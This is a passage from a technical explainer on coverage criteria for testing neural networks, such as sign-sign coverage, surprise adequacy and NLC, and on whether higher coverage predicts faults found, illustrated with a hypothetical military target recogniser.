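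They also compared two image networks of very different quality, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and the other with 1,536. Sign-sign coverage for one set of pairs was 99.7% on the larger network and 100% on the smaller, but 1.6% of the tests were adversarial on the larger and 7.6% on the smaller. A buyer could not have told from the coverage figures which network was better, but could have told from the share of adversarial tests.

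The best evidence for sign-sign coverage comes from an experiment with unaltered images. Sun and colleagues measured coverage on the MNIST images of the digit 0, then added the 1s, the 2s and so on. NC, at a threshold of zero, exceeded 90% on the 0s alone, as did k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) with two sections. Sign-sign coverage rose steadily as they added digits, which suggests that it still responds to variety after NC has stopped. But each new digit also added about 1,000 images, and they did not check how much 1,000 more images of the same digit would have raised coverage.

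Even with all 10,000 images, sign-sign coverage reached at most about 30%. The figures near 100% came from generated tests. If a supplier reports sign-sign coverage of 95%, the test suite almost certainly contains many artificial inputs, and the figure is weak evidence of how varied the real photographs were.

### Why a stricter criterion need not find more faults

Sun and colleagues rank the criteria by strictness. They call criterion A weaker than criterion B if every test suite that reaches 100% coverage on B also reaches 100% on A.

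| Full coverage on | Guarantees full coverage on | Only if engineers define "significant change" to suit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | NC at a threshold of 0 | No |
| Value-sign | NC at a threshold of 0 | No |
| Value-sign | Top-k neuron coverage | Yes |
| Sign-value | KMNC; upper half of neuron boundary coverage | Yes |
| Value-value | KMNC; upper half of neuron boundary coverage; top-k neuron coverage | Yes |

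If a pair of neurons is covered under sign-sign coverage, the later neuron changed sign between the two tests, so it was on in one of them. This doesn't guarantee that its activation exceeded a threshold of 0.75, because a neuron that goes from −0.1 to 0.1 has also changed sign.

Most of the other rankings depend on a choice the engineers make. In the appendix to the earlier version of the paper, Sun and colleagues prove that sign-value coverage is stricter than KMNC by defining a significant change as one that puts the neuron's value in a particular section of its training range. This definition builds the KMNC requirement into the sign-value criterion. The proof does not apply to the definition they used in their experiments, which required the later neuron's value to at least double.

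Safety coverage is at the top of the ranking and requires a test for every on/off pattern of the entire network. Sun and colleagues rank it above sign-sign coverage but consider it impossible to compute in practice.

This ranking compares what the criteria require, not how well the tests find faults. It also applies only at 100% coverage, which eight of the ten MNIST networks did not reach on sign-sign coverage. A suite with 95% sign-sign coverage need not have higher NC than one with 85%.

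Suppose that one test suite for the recogniser contains thousands of slightly altered photographs of tanks in summer and achieves full sign-sign coverage. A second suite contains 50 ordinary photographs and achieves only full NC, but one photograph shows a tank under snow, which the recogniser labels as background. Only the second suite reveals this failure, even though it meets a less strict criterion. A stricter criterion predicts faults better only if the extra items it requires tend to lead testers to inputs that the network gets wrong, and this needs to be shown by experiment. Inozemtseva and Holmes found no such advantage for ordinary code, and in 2025 Guo and colleagues still listed the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem for neural networks.

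### Combinations within a layer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) borrowed another idea from software testing in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*. Most software faults involve an interaction between only a few settings, so testers can try every combination of any two or three settings instead of every combination of all of them. Their tool, DeepCT, applies this to neurons in the same layer. It treats each neuron as either on or off, so two neurons have four possible combinations: both off, both on, only the first on, or only the second on.

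DeepCT reports two main figures. Dense coverage is the share of all these settings that the tests produced. Sparse coverage is the share of neuron groups for which the tests produced every setting:

dense coverage = (settings produced, summed over all groups) / (2ᵗ × number of groups)

sparse coverage = (groups with all 2ᵗ settings produced) / (number of groups)

where t is the number of neurons in a group. In the recogniser example from the previous section, neurons P, Q and R had activations above zero on all four test images, so NC at a threshold of zero was 100%. The three neurons form three groups of two, and each group was only ever in the "both on" setting. Dense coverage is therefore 3 out of 12, or 25%, and sparse coverage is 0%.

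Ma and colleagues tested DeepCT on two MNIST networks with 160 and 316 hidden neurons. They first made 10,000 random alterations to each of 1,000 images, which produced adversarial examples for 266 of the images on at least one network. They then chose 50 of the other 734 images and used a solver to generate tests from them that raised two-neuron coverage. These tests included adversarial examples for all 50 images on both networks.

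That result is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the 50 images from those on which random testing had already failed. Like Sun and colleagues' solver, theirs minimised the change to each image. DeepCT found an adversarial example for every image after generating tests for the first hidden layer alone, when sparse coverage was 60% on one network and 47% on the other. Raising sparse coverage above 90% exposed no further vulnerable images, though it increased the share of tests that were adversarial.

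Sekhon and Fleming proposed combining the two approaches, with a criterion that takes in relationships both within a layer and between layers.

### Paths that matter to a decision

The pair and combination criteria give every neuron equal weight, whether or not it affected the network's answer. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, count only neurons that contributed substantially to a decision. Their neuron path coverage works as follows:

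1. Run an input and take the score for the label that the network chose.
2. Share out that score among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, and repeat this layer by layer back to the input. This technique is called layer-wise relevance propagation.
3. In each layer, keep the neurons with the largest shares until they account for a set proportion of the score, such as 80%. The neurons kept in all the layers form the input's critical decision path.
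4. Do this for the whole training set. For each label, group similar paths into a few clusters, and keep the neurons that appear in most of a cluster's paths. The result is a typical path for that cluster.
5. Compare each test's path with the typical paths for the label that the network gave it.

For the comparison, the structural version of the measure (SNPC) divides the number of neurons that two paths share in a layer by the number that appear in either. If a test's critical neurons are P and Q and the typical path has P and R, the similarity is 1/3. The range from 0 to 1 is cut into m equal bands, and coverage is the share of bands that the tests reach:

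SNPC = (bands reached) / (labels × clusters per label × layers × m)

A second version, ANPC, uses the distance between the activations of the test and those of the most similar training example in the cluster.

Despite its name, the measure counts how many degrees of similarity to the typical paths the tests produced, not how many paths they exercised. To reach 100%, the recogniser would have to label some inputs as tanks even though their critical neurons had almost nothing in common with those of any tank in the training data. Such inputs may not exist, and engineers would hope that they don't. The number of tests also limits the score, because each test can reach only one band per layer of each typical path for its own label. With three labels and the 200 bands that Xie and colleagues used, 100 tests could not score above 17%.

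Xie and colleagues first checked that the paths matter. On five networks, setting an input's critical neurons to zero changed the network's answer for at least 95.8% of training images. Setting all the other neurons to zero changed it for no more than 1.9% on four of the networks and 13.9% on the fifth, which was trained on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the method finds the neurons behind a decision, whether the decision is right or wrong, although on the ImageNet network it selected about half of each layer.

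They then replaced between 1% and 10% of the images in a 1,000-image suite with images the network got wrong. Both versions of neuron path coverage rose more steadily than NC, KMNC and the other measures they tried. However, they rescaled each measure's changes by its own range, so their graphs show whether coverage rose or fell but not whether the change was large enough to notice.

Structural path coverage was also higher when a suite's outputs were spread more evenly across the labels, with an average correlation of 0.61 for suites of 100 inputs and 0.87 for suites of 500. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of the measure. A suite whose inputs all receive the same label can reach only that label's bands, so with ten labels its coverage cannot exceed 10%.

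Excluding preparatory work on the training data, the structural version of neuron path coverage took two minutes for 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with half a minute for neuron coverage. Neuron path coverage works only for classifiers without feedback loops, so it would suit the recogniser.

### How the cost grows with the network

The table shows how many items each approach would have to cover in a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

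| What the criterion counts | Calculation | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 10 × 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Pairs in adjacent layers | 9 × 1,000² | 9 million |
| Settings of two neurons in a layer | 10 × 499,500 × 4 | 20 million |
| Settings of three neurons in a layer | 10 × 166,167,000 × 8 | 13 billion |
| Settings of chains through three layers | 8 × 1,000³ × 8 | 64 billion |
| Settings of chains through all ten layers | 1,000¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ | about 10³³ |

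The last two rows count every chain of connected neurons, whether or not it affects the decision, as an earlier criterion called DeepPath does. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the number of neurons, quadruples the number of pairs and multiplies the number of ten-layer chains by 1,024. Neuron path coverage avoids this growth because its number of bands does not depend on layer width.

The amount of computation depends on more than the number of items. Measuring NC requires processing each test once, but measuring sign-sign coverage requires comparing tests two at a time, and 10,000 tests make about 50 million pairs. Ma and colleagues doubted that their own solver would scale to practical networks.

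Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, assessed which criteria were practical to run on transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. They ruled out DeepCT and DeepPath because the number of items grows exponentially with the size of the group or the length of the chain. Sign-sign coverage and top-k neuron coverage grow more slowly but still required too much computation. They excluded neuron path coverage because relevance propagation is often impractical in testing and does not suit models that generate text.

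Ren and colleagues kept mostly single-neuron criteria: NC, KMNC, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage. They also kept neural coverage (NLC), which measures how activations in a layer spread and vary together, and causality-aware coverage, which uses the test activations to estimate how many of the connections between neurons show a detectable effect. Causality-aware coverage was the only criterion they kept that measured interactions between layers, and they ran it on just three layers of each model.

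## Measuring the distance and spread of activations

Most of the criteria described so far record only whether the tests cover or miss an item, and discard the exact activation values. If a neuron's activation never exceeds 1 on the training data, strong neuron activation coverage treats a test activation of 1.01 the same as one of 50. Surprise adequacy and neural coverage (NLC) use the values themselves. Surprise adequacy measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data, and NLC measures how widely activations spread over a whole test suite.

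### Scoring how surprising an input is

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, define surprise adequacy as a score for a single input. The score is high when the input's activation trace, the list of activations it produces in a chosen set of neurons, is unlike those of the training inputs. They argue that a good test suite should include inputs at every level of surprise, from images much like the training data to very different ones.

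They offer two ways to calculate the score. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one. It places a small bell-shaped curve on each training trace and averages their heights at the new trace:

density(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(trace of x − trace of training input i)

LSA(x) = −log density(x)

where n is the number of training inputs and K is the bell-shaped curve, whose width is called the bandwidth. For a classifier, the sum includes only the training inputs that received the same label as x, so the recogniser's "tank" images are compared only with other "tank" images. To keep the calculation manageable, Kim, Feldt and Yoo use a single layer and leave out neurons whose activations hardly vary.

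LSA has no upper limit. With only one training trace, moving x ten bandwidths away from it adds 50 to the score, and moving it 60 bandwidths away adds 1,800.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio:

DSA(x) = a / b

where a is the distance from x's trace to the nearest training trace with the same label, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label. Suppose the recogniser labels a test image as a tank, with activations of 0.7 for neuron P and 0.3 for neuron Q. The nearest "tank" trace in the training data is (0.9, 0.3), which is 0.2 away. The nearest trace to that one with another label is a lorry at (0.5, 0.6), a distance of 0.5. DSA is therefore 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. DSA works only for classifiers, whereas LSA also works for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle.

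Surprise is correlated with failures. Kim, Feldt and Yoo ranked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by surprise and found that the networks were less accurate on the more surprising ones. They also trained a simple classifier to separate adversarial examples from ordinary test images using only their surprise. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the classifier scored between 97% and 99% on MNIST and between 72% and 93% on CIFAR-10 using DSA, depending on the attack.

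LSA can perform much worse on some layers than on others. Against one attack on the MNIST network, it scored 99.6% when calculated from one layer but 38% from the last hidden layer, where the adversarial examples were less surprising than the ordinary images.

LSA's results also vary when a network is retrained. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same MNIST design 100 times and found that LSA's score for detecting adversarial examples ranged from 88% to 96%. They recommend averaging LSA over several independently trained networks. That is sensible in research, but a missile carries one particular network, and the average may not describe it.

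They also tried realistic corruptions, such as changes in contrast. On these, the average score fell from 92% to 78% for LSA and from 97% to 84% for DSA. For a target recogniser, the lower figures are probably the better guide, because dust and glare are more common than adversarial examples.

DSA is slow on large training sets because it compares every test with every training trace. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the program and cut the time for 10,000 MNIST images on a laptop from almost five minutes to 13 seconds. Using a third of the training data reduced detection of adversarial examples by less than 1%. In another group's experiments, DSA took more than 12 hours on one test suite for ImageNet, which has over a million training images.

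### Turning surprise into a percentage

To get a coverage figure, Kim, Feldt and Yoo choose an upper limit U and divide the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test's score:

surprise coverage = (buckets containing at least one test) / n

Suppose that ten test images have DSA scores of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, and that there are ten buckets. The result depends on the upper limit:

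| Upper limit | Width of each bucket | Buckets reached | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |

The tests and the network are the same in every row, so a supplier could raise the figure by lowering the limit. Any test that scored above the new limit would no longer count.

Some limit is necessary, because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being relevant. Kim, Feldt and Yoo give the example of showing a traffic sign to a network that classifies animals. But they chose their limits by hand, and the limits for LSA differ by a factor of 400:

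| Network | Upper limit for LSA | Coverage on the standard test set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 2,000 | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 46.2% |
| Dave-2 (steering) | 150 | 30.0% |
| Chauffeur (steering) | 5 | 48.9% |

Each range had 1,000 buckets, so a bucket was 2 units wide for MNIST and 0.005 for Chauffeur. These percentages therefore don't show that Chauffeur's tests were more thorough. As with k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), the number of tests also limits the percentage, so 100 tests could cover at most 10% of 1,000 buckets.

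One alternative is to fix the width of the buckets and report how many the tests reached. A reader can then work out the percentage for any limit. If the tests reach 50 buckets of width 10, all below 1,000, coverage is 50% with a limit of 1,000 and 25% with a limit of 2,000.

Surprise coverage saturates less readily than neuron coverage (NC). When Kim, Feldt and Yoo added 5,000 adversarial examples to the MNIST test set, the LSA version rose from 29.5% to 62.0% and the DSA version from 46.0% to 72.3%, while NC rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. But this also means that much of a high surprise coverage score can come from artificial images. A buyer should ask which tests covered the high-surprise buckets, since a picture of a tank under snow and a picture from a broken camera might fall in the same bucket.

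### How NLC measures spread

Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed NLC in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, which they presented at a software engineering conference in 2023. They argue that a neuron is the wrong unit to count because the neurons in a layer process an input jointly. They list eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It should describe activations as continuous numbers.
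2. It should capture correlations between neurons.
3. It should reflect how a layer's activations are distributed.
4. It should respond to how densely activations cluster.
5. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data.
6. It should suit the matrix arithmetic that graphics processors do quickly.
7. It should be cheap to update as new tests arrive.
8. It should have no settings for the user to choose.

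By their own assessment, NLC is the only criterion that meets all eight.

NLC starts from the variance of each neuron, which is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. For each pair of neurons it adds the covariance, which is positive if their activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises:

variance of neuron i = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ)²

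covariance of neurons i and j = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ) × (aⱼ − mean of aⱼ)

layer score = (1/m²) × (sum of the absolute covariances over every i and j)

NLC = sum of the layer scores

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i on a test and m is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so the sum includes both.

For the four test images in the earlier example, neurons P, Q and R have these covariances:

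| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.105 | −0.037 | −0.030 |
| Q | −0.037 | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| R | −0.030 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

The nine absolute values add up to 0.297, and dividing by 9 gives a layer score of 0.033. With only the two tank images, the score would be 0.004. NC at a threshold of 0 is 100% in both cases, so in this example only NLC reflects the loss of variety.

### The evidence for NLC

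Yuan and colleagues could not measure the true diversity of a test suite, so they built suites whose order of diversity they thought was obvious. They added random noise to 100 test images to make 10,000 altered copies, then did the same on a larger scale to make 100,000. They reasoned that a good criterion should rank the 10,000 ordinary test images highest, then the 100,000 copies, then the 10,000 copies. They also made adversarial examples from the training images, using two standard attacks, CW and PGD, and expected these to score higher than the ordinary tests because they reveal more failures.

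The table gives their results for a ResNet50 network trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the increase over the score for the training data.

| Test suite | NC at 0.75 (percentage points) | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary test images | 2.15 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 4.54 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 2.52 | 0.05 |
| CW adversarial examples | 0.90 | 2.4 |
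| PGD adversarial examples | 1.43 | 22.9 |

NLC ranked the suites in the expected order, but NC did not. NLC also ranked the noisy copies as expected on all the other classifiers, including one for text. Most earlier criteria gave the largest suite the highest score, which suggests they reflected the number of inputs more than their diversity. Surprise coverage usually gave the 10,000 noisy copies a higher score than the ordinary images, because noise makes an image unlike the training data without making the suite more varied.

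Neuron boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage and the DSA version of surprise coverage also rose on the adversarial examples. To find out why, Yuan and colleagues applied adversarial changes to 1,000 test images but kept only changes that left the network's answer the same. They expected these harmless images to score above zero but below the full test set, which was ten times larger. Only NLC gave scores in that range on all three networks with both attacks. They concluded that the other criteria rose because the images had been altered, not because the alterations caused failures.

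### Why adding tests can lower NLC

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute both the design of NLC and the evidence for it. Two of the five, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier devised surprise coverage, a rival measure that did badly in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. The paper's main objection, however, is arithmetical, so anyone can check it.

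Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 leaves the mean at 0 but lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The score drops by more than a third, even though the larger suite contains every test in the smaller one and the new tests may be important borderline cases.

This is common, because a new test lowers a neuron's variance whenever the neuron's activation on that test is within about one standard deviation of its mean, as most activations usually are. The exact limit is the standard deviation multiplied by √((n + 1)/n), where n is the number of tests so far. Ren and colleagues print the fraction upside down, which makes little difference for a large suite.

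Ren and colleagues also observed the effect on language models. When they added adversarial examples to ordinary text inputs, NLC fell in all 13 comparisons, making the test suite look worse even though the new tests reveal failures.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance could fall, so they update the score only when it rises. In the example, a program that has already processed +10 and −10 discards +5 and −5, and the variance stays at 100. But if +5 and −5 come first, the variance rises from 0 to 25, and then to 62.5 when +10 and −10 arrive. The score therefore depends on the order of the tests. It can also depend on batch size, because a program that processes all four tests as one batch gets 62.5 in any order.

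To see how much this matters, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the test sets 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the lowest NLC was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. These differences are small compared with the gaps in Yuan and colleagues' results, but they would matter if a contract set a minimum score, because a supplier who fell 5% short could reshuffle the tests until the network passed.

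Ren and colleagues found the increase-only version just as problematic. Its value fell in four of their 13 comparisons when they added adversarial examples. This could not happen if the original tests always ran first and in the same order, and they attribute the inconsistency to test order.

### No maximum, and one dominant layer

NLC has no upper limit, so it cannot be expressed as a percentage. Yuan and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that nobody can yet eliminate wrong predictions, and they advise developers to push the score as high as they can. They suggest that when the variance stops rising, the tests have generally explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. But the variance would also stay roughly the same if developers added a thousand more photographs of tanks in summer to a test set that had none in snow.

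The size of the score also depends on arbitrary features of the network. In a simple ReLU network, an engineer can multiply one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing the network's outputs. The activations of the first of these layers become ten times larger, and its layer score becomes a hundred times larger. An engineer therefore can't tell from an NLC of 400 for one recogniser and 4 for another which one had better tests.

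Differences in scale between layers also distort the total. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of NLC on every network and dataset they tried, so a supplier who quotes the total is in effect reporting one layer. Yuan and colleagues had set out to combine information from all the layers. Relying on the last layer might still be tolerable, since the deepest layers carry the most abstract features and earlier researchers often chose to measure only those. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend a separate figure for each layer.

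Adding up absolute covariances loses information within a layer too. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues give two covariance matrices for three neurons. In one, the first neuron is correlated with the second and the second with the third. In the other, only the first and third are correlated, but twice as strongly, so both matrices give the same layer score. They suggest using the determinant instead, a standard measure of the volume the data occupy. The determinant is 56 for one matrix and 48 for the other.

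The determinant would take longer to calculate and, as they acknowledge, would leave NLC's other problems unsolved. It would also be zero for any layer in which even one neuron gave the same activation on every test. ReLU networks often contain such neurons. TinyTaxiNet, for example, has 11 inactive ones.

### Whether the original comparison was fair

Yuan and colleagues' results depend on their assumptions about which test suites should score higher. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that these assumptions need not hold, because the network may respond differently to noisy copies that look alike to a person, and 100 well-chosen images may represent a large test set.

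To test this on CIFAR-10, they grouped the test images into 100 clusters by their activations, took one image from each cluster and made noisy copies. They then compared the distribution of the copies' activations with that of the full test set, using a measure where 0 means identical. These copies scored 0.00008, while copies of 100 images from a single cluster scored 0.011. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images, which is what Yuan and colleagues had used, scored 0.00006.

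The ranking therefore depends on how one defines diversity, but 100 photographs may still test the recogniser less thoroughly than 10,000. Two suites can have similar distributions of activations even if only one includes the rare conditions in which the recogniser fails.

Their objection to the ranking by faults is stronger. A suite consisting only of adversarial examples may reveal many failures while leaving most ordinary inputs untested, so there is no reason to expect higher coverage from it. In conventional software, a single test that exposes a fault usually covers less code than a broad suite that exposes none.

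They also doubt that Yuan and colleagues' harmlessly altered images were weak tests, since the alterations push images closer to the point where the network changes its answer. They created 101 mutants, networks with a deliberately introduced mistake, and counted how many each test suite detected. The ordinary images detected 44 and the altered ones 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they are worse.

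Ren and colleagues repeated the noisy-copy experiment with text, and the results were less favourable to NLC. It put the three suites in the expected order in only one of five comparisons, while KMNC did so in 14 of 15. NLC gave the ordinary inputs the highest score in all five, but put the two sets of copies in the wrong order in four. Its score also rose as expected when they added inputs from a new category. NLC seems to distinguish a varied suite from a repetitive one fairly reliably, but is less reliable at finer distinctions.

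Kim, Humbatova and colleagues still accept that NLC can guide programs that generate tests, since these programs look for inputs that raise the score without anyone needing to know its maximum. They describe Yuan and colleagues' experiment on this use as properly designed. In that experiment, NLC-guided changes to CIFAR-10 images produced 8,716 wrong answers from 10,000 images, compared with 4,730 for random changes. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also think NLC may help researchers compare test suites, provided its tendency to fall is dealt with.

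### What a stopping rule needs

A developer who wants to know when to stop testing needs more from a measure than a program that generates tests does. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues identify three properties. The score must never fall when engineers add tests, it must not depend on the order of the tests, and it must have a known maximum. The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Never falls when tests are added | Independent of order | Known maximum |
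|---|---|---|---|
| NC and KMNC | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Surprise coverage | Yes | Yes | 100%, once the limit and buckets are fixed |
| NLC, original formula | No | Yes | None |
| NLC, counting only increases | Yes, if new tests run last | No | None |

Counting covered items guarantees the first two properties, because covered items stay covered when tests are added, and the same tests cover the same items in any order. But someone has to choose thresholds or buckets, which Yuan and colleagues were trying to avoid. Guo and colleagues likewise list NLC as needing no such settings but being unable to report a percentage.

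Kim, Humbatova and colleagues think a continuous measure might have the first two properties, perhaps the volume that the activations fill, but they warn it might be hard to interpret as a percentage. A crude version for a single neuron would be the share of its training range between the lowest and highest test activations. For neuron P, with test activations from 0.10 to 0.90 and a training range of 0 to 1, the share is 80%. Adding tests cannot lower this figure, their order does not affect it, and it cannot exceed 100%. However, two extreme images could bring it to 100% even if no test produced an activation between them.

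The maximum must also be achievable. Some surprise buckets may contain no natural inputs, just as some neurons never activate, and a team that insisted on 100% would have to fill those buckets with artificial images. A measure can have all three properties and still be uninformative. For example, the share of a planned 10,000 tests that engineers have completed has all three, but it would reach 100% even if every test used the same photograph.

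## Checking whether higher coverage goes with more faults found

A well-defined coverage measure can still be a poor guide to test quality. To check a measure, researchers take many test suites for the same network and see whether those with higher coverage find more faults. They have found only a weak link on ordinary test images. Coverage rises much more easily when the tests include adversarial examples, which is one reason the conclusions in early papers were more favorable than those in later ones.

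### Setting up the check

Suppose a supplier claims that high neuron coverage (NC) shows its target recogniser was thoroughly tested. An evaluator with access to the network could check whether NC deserves that trust:

1. Fix the network, the coverage criterion and all its settings before looking at any results.
2. Assemble a large pool of labelled natural inputs that the supplier did not use for training.
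3. Draw many test suites at random from the pool, all of the same size.
4. For each suite, calculate coverage and count the faults that the wrong outputs reveal.
5. Rank the suites by coverage and again by faults, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
6. Repeat with suites of other sizes, and report every result.

The usual choice for step 5 is Spearman's rank correlation. If no two suites tie, the formula is:

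ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of suites and d is the difference between a suite's two ranks. The coefficient runs from 1 (identical rankings) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed rankings). The table shows invented results for five suites of 100 images.

| Test suite | Neuron coverage | Faults found | Coverage rank | Fault rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
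| B | 64% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 66% | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 70% | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 73% | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. With only five suites, a coefficient this high would occur by chance more than one time in five.

As a rough rule, if there is no real relation, the coefficient will fall within 2/√n of zero about 95% of the time, where n is the number of test suites. That range is ±0.26 for 60 suites and ±0.10 for 400. Researchers call a coefficient outside the range statistically significant. A coefficient inside it does not rule out a relation, since with 60 suites a real correlation of 0.1 would usually produce one.

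Drawing more suites takes little extra computation, because the evaluator can record every activation once and reuse the records. But extra suites don't compensate for a small pool, because they draw on the same few wrong outputs. The correlation is also harder to measure for accurate networks. A recogniser that is right 99% of the time makes about one mistake per 100 images, so most suites of 100 would reveal no faults or one, leaving little variation to correlate with coverage.

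### Why the suites must be the same size

As with ordinary code, a larger test suite tends to have higher coverage and find more faults. If an evaluator mixes suites of different sizes, coverage and the number of faults found will rise together even if coverage is useless for predicting how well a suite finds faults. In this invented example, suites with higher coverage tend to find slightly fewer faults at every size, yet coverage and faults found have a strong positive correlation when all sizes are combined.

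| Suite size | Coverage and faults found in each of three suites | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images | 40%, 7 faults; 42%, 5 faults; 44%, 6 faults | −0.5 |
| 400 images | 55%, 15 faults; 57%, 13 faults; 59%, 14 faults | −0.5 |
| 1,000 images | 70%, 30 faults; 72%, 28 faults; 74%, 29 faults | −0.5 |
| All nine suites | | 0.85 |

For the same reason, an experiment that adds altered images to a test set needs a comparison suite with the same number of harmless additions.

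Random suites of equal size tend to resemble one another, so their coverage varies little, as the debate about code coverage showed. Holding size constant therefore makes the check unable to show what would happen if engineers deliberately chose tests for high coverage. An evaluator can find out by comparing suites built for coverage with random suites of the same size, as researchers have done for Java programs.

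### Counting faults rather than wrong outputs

Suppose the recogniser gives 12 wrong outputs on one test suite, each time labelling a tank under snow as background. On another suite it gives five wrong outputs, for a tank under snow, a tank half hidden by trees, a tank against a low sun, a distant tank that it misses, and a lorry with a long load that it labels as a tank. The 12 failures probably have one cause and the five probably have several, so the engineers would learn more from the suite with fewer failures.

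In ordinary software, an engineer can trace failures to a faulty line of code. A neural network has no such line, so researchers have to estimate the number of faults. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, did this by grouping similar failures:

1. They ran the training and test images through the network and collected every image that it got wrong.
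2. They described each of these images by 512 numbers from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet photographs, and added the correct label and the wrong one.
3. They compressed these descriptions into fewer dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to find dense groups.
4. They counted each group as one fault and discarded images that belonged to no group.

On a network with 1,215 wrong outputs in its test set, this gave 85 faults.

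To check that the groups were meaningful, they took each of the ten largest groups for two networks, retrained the network with 85% of the group's images added to the training data, and tested it on the other 15%. On average, retraining corrected 67% of the held-back images on one network and 69% on the other, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. Images in the same group therefore seem to share a cause. Because retraining also corrected some images in other groups, either the groups are not fully separate or retraining of any kind corrects some borderline images.

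The method has two drawbacks for testing a weapon. The researchers discarded between 56 and 213 test images per network as outliers because they considered frequent faults more important. A single ambulance labelled as a tank might be discarded in the same way. Counting groups also gives every fault equal weight, whether the recogniser misses a tank or mistakes a civilian lorry for one. An evaluator should therefore look through the discarded failures and count the most dangerous kinds separately.

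Whether one counts failures or faults matters less for small suites. If a suite of 100 images contains a dozen failures from 85 possible groups, few of them will share a group unless some groups are very large. In a suite of 1,000 images, many more failures will share a group.

### Results on natural images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that an earlier study by Li and colleagues (2019) found no strong correlation between structural coverage and the number of wrong outputs on natural inputs. A 2020 study of neural networks by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied Java programs) found much the same. Both studies did find a positive correlation when the test suites contained adversarial examples. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study on a related question, found that retraining on data with higher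 coverage did not steadily improve a network's quality.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used only natural images and counted faults instead of failures. They tested six combinations of network and dataset. The datasets included Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and SVHN (street photographs of house numbers). For each combination, they drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images). At each size, they correlated the number of faults with coverage on seven criteria, which gave 35 results per network.

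| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Wrong outputs in test set | Estimated faults | Significant positive results for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,542 | 137 | 2 of 35 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 87.9% | 1,215 | 85 | 6 of 35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 88% | 1,157 | 141 | 2 of 35 |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 82.9% | 1,707 | 187 | 3 of 35 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 86% | 1,384 | 177 | 3 of 35 |
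| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,009 | 147 | 2 of 35 |

Only 18 of the 210 results were positive and significant. Chance alone would produce about five, so there may be some relation between coverage and faults found, but no criterion showed it consistently. The distance-based version of surprise coverage had no significant positive results. The likelihood-based version had three out of 30, and strong neuron activation coverage had two.

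The size of the coefficients is more informative than the number that reached significance. The last two columns of the next table summarise 20 coefficients for each measure, from both MNIST networks, the Fashion-MNIST network and the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network. The bottom row is for geometric diversity, which measures how varied the images are without using the network under test.

| Measure | Significant positive results | Range of coefficients | Average |
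|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.1 | 2 of 30 | −0.22 to 0.29 | 0.09 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), 1,000 sections | 5 of 30 | −0.13 to 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Top-3 neuron coverage | 4 of 30 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 0.17 |
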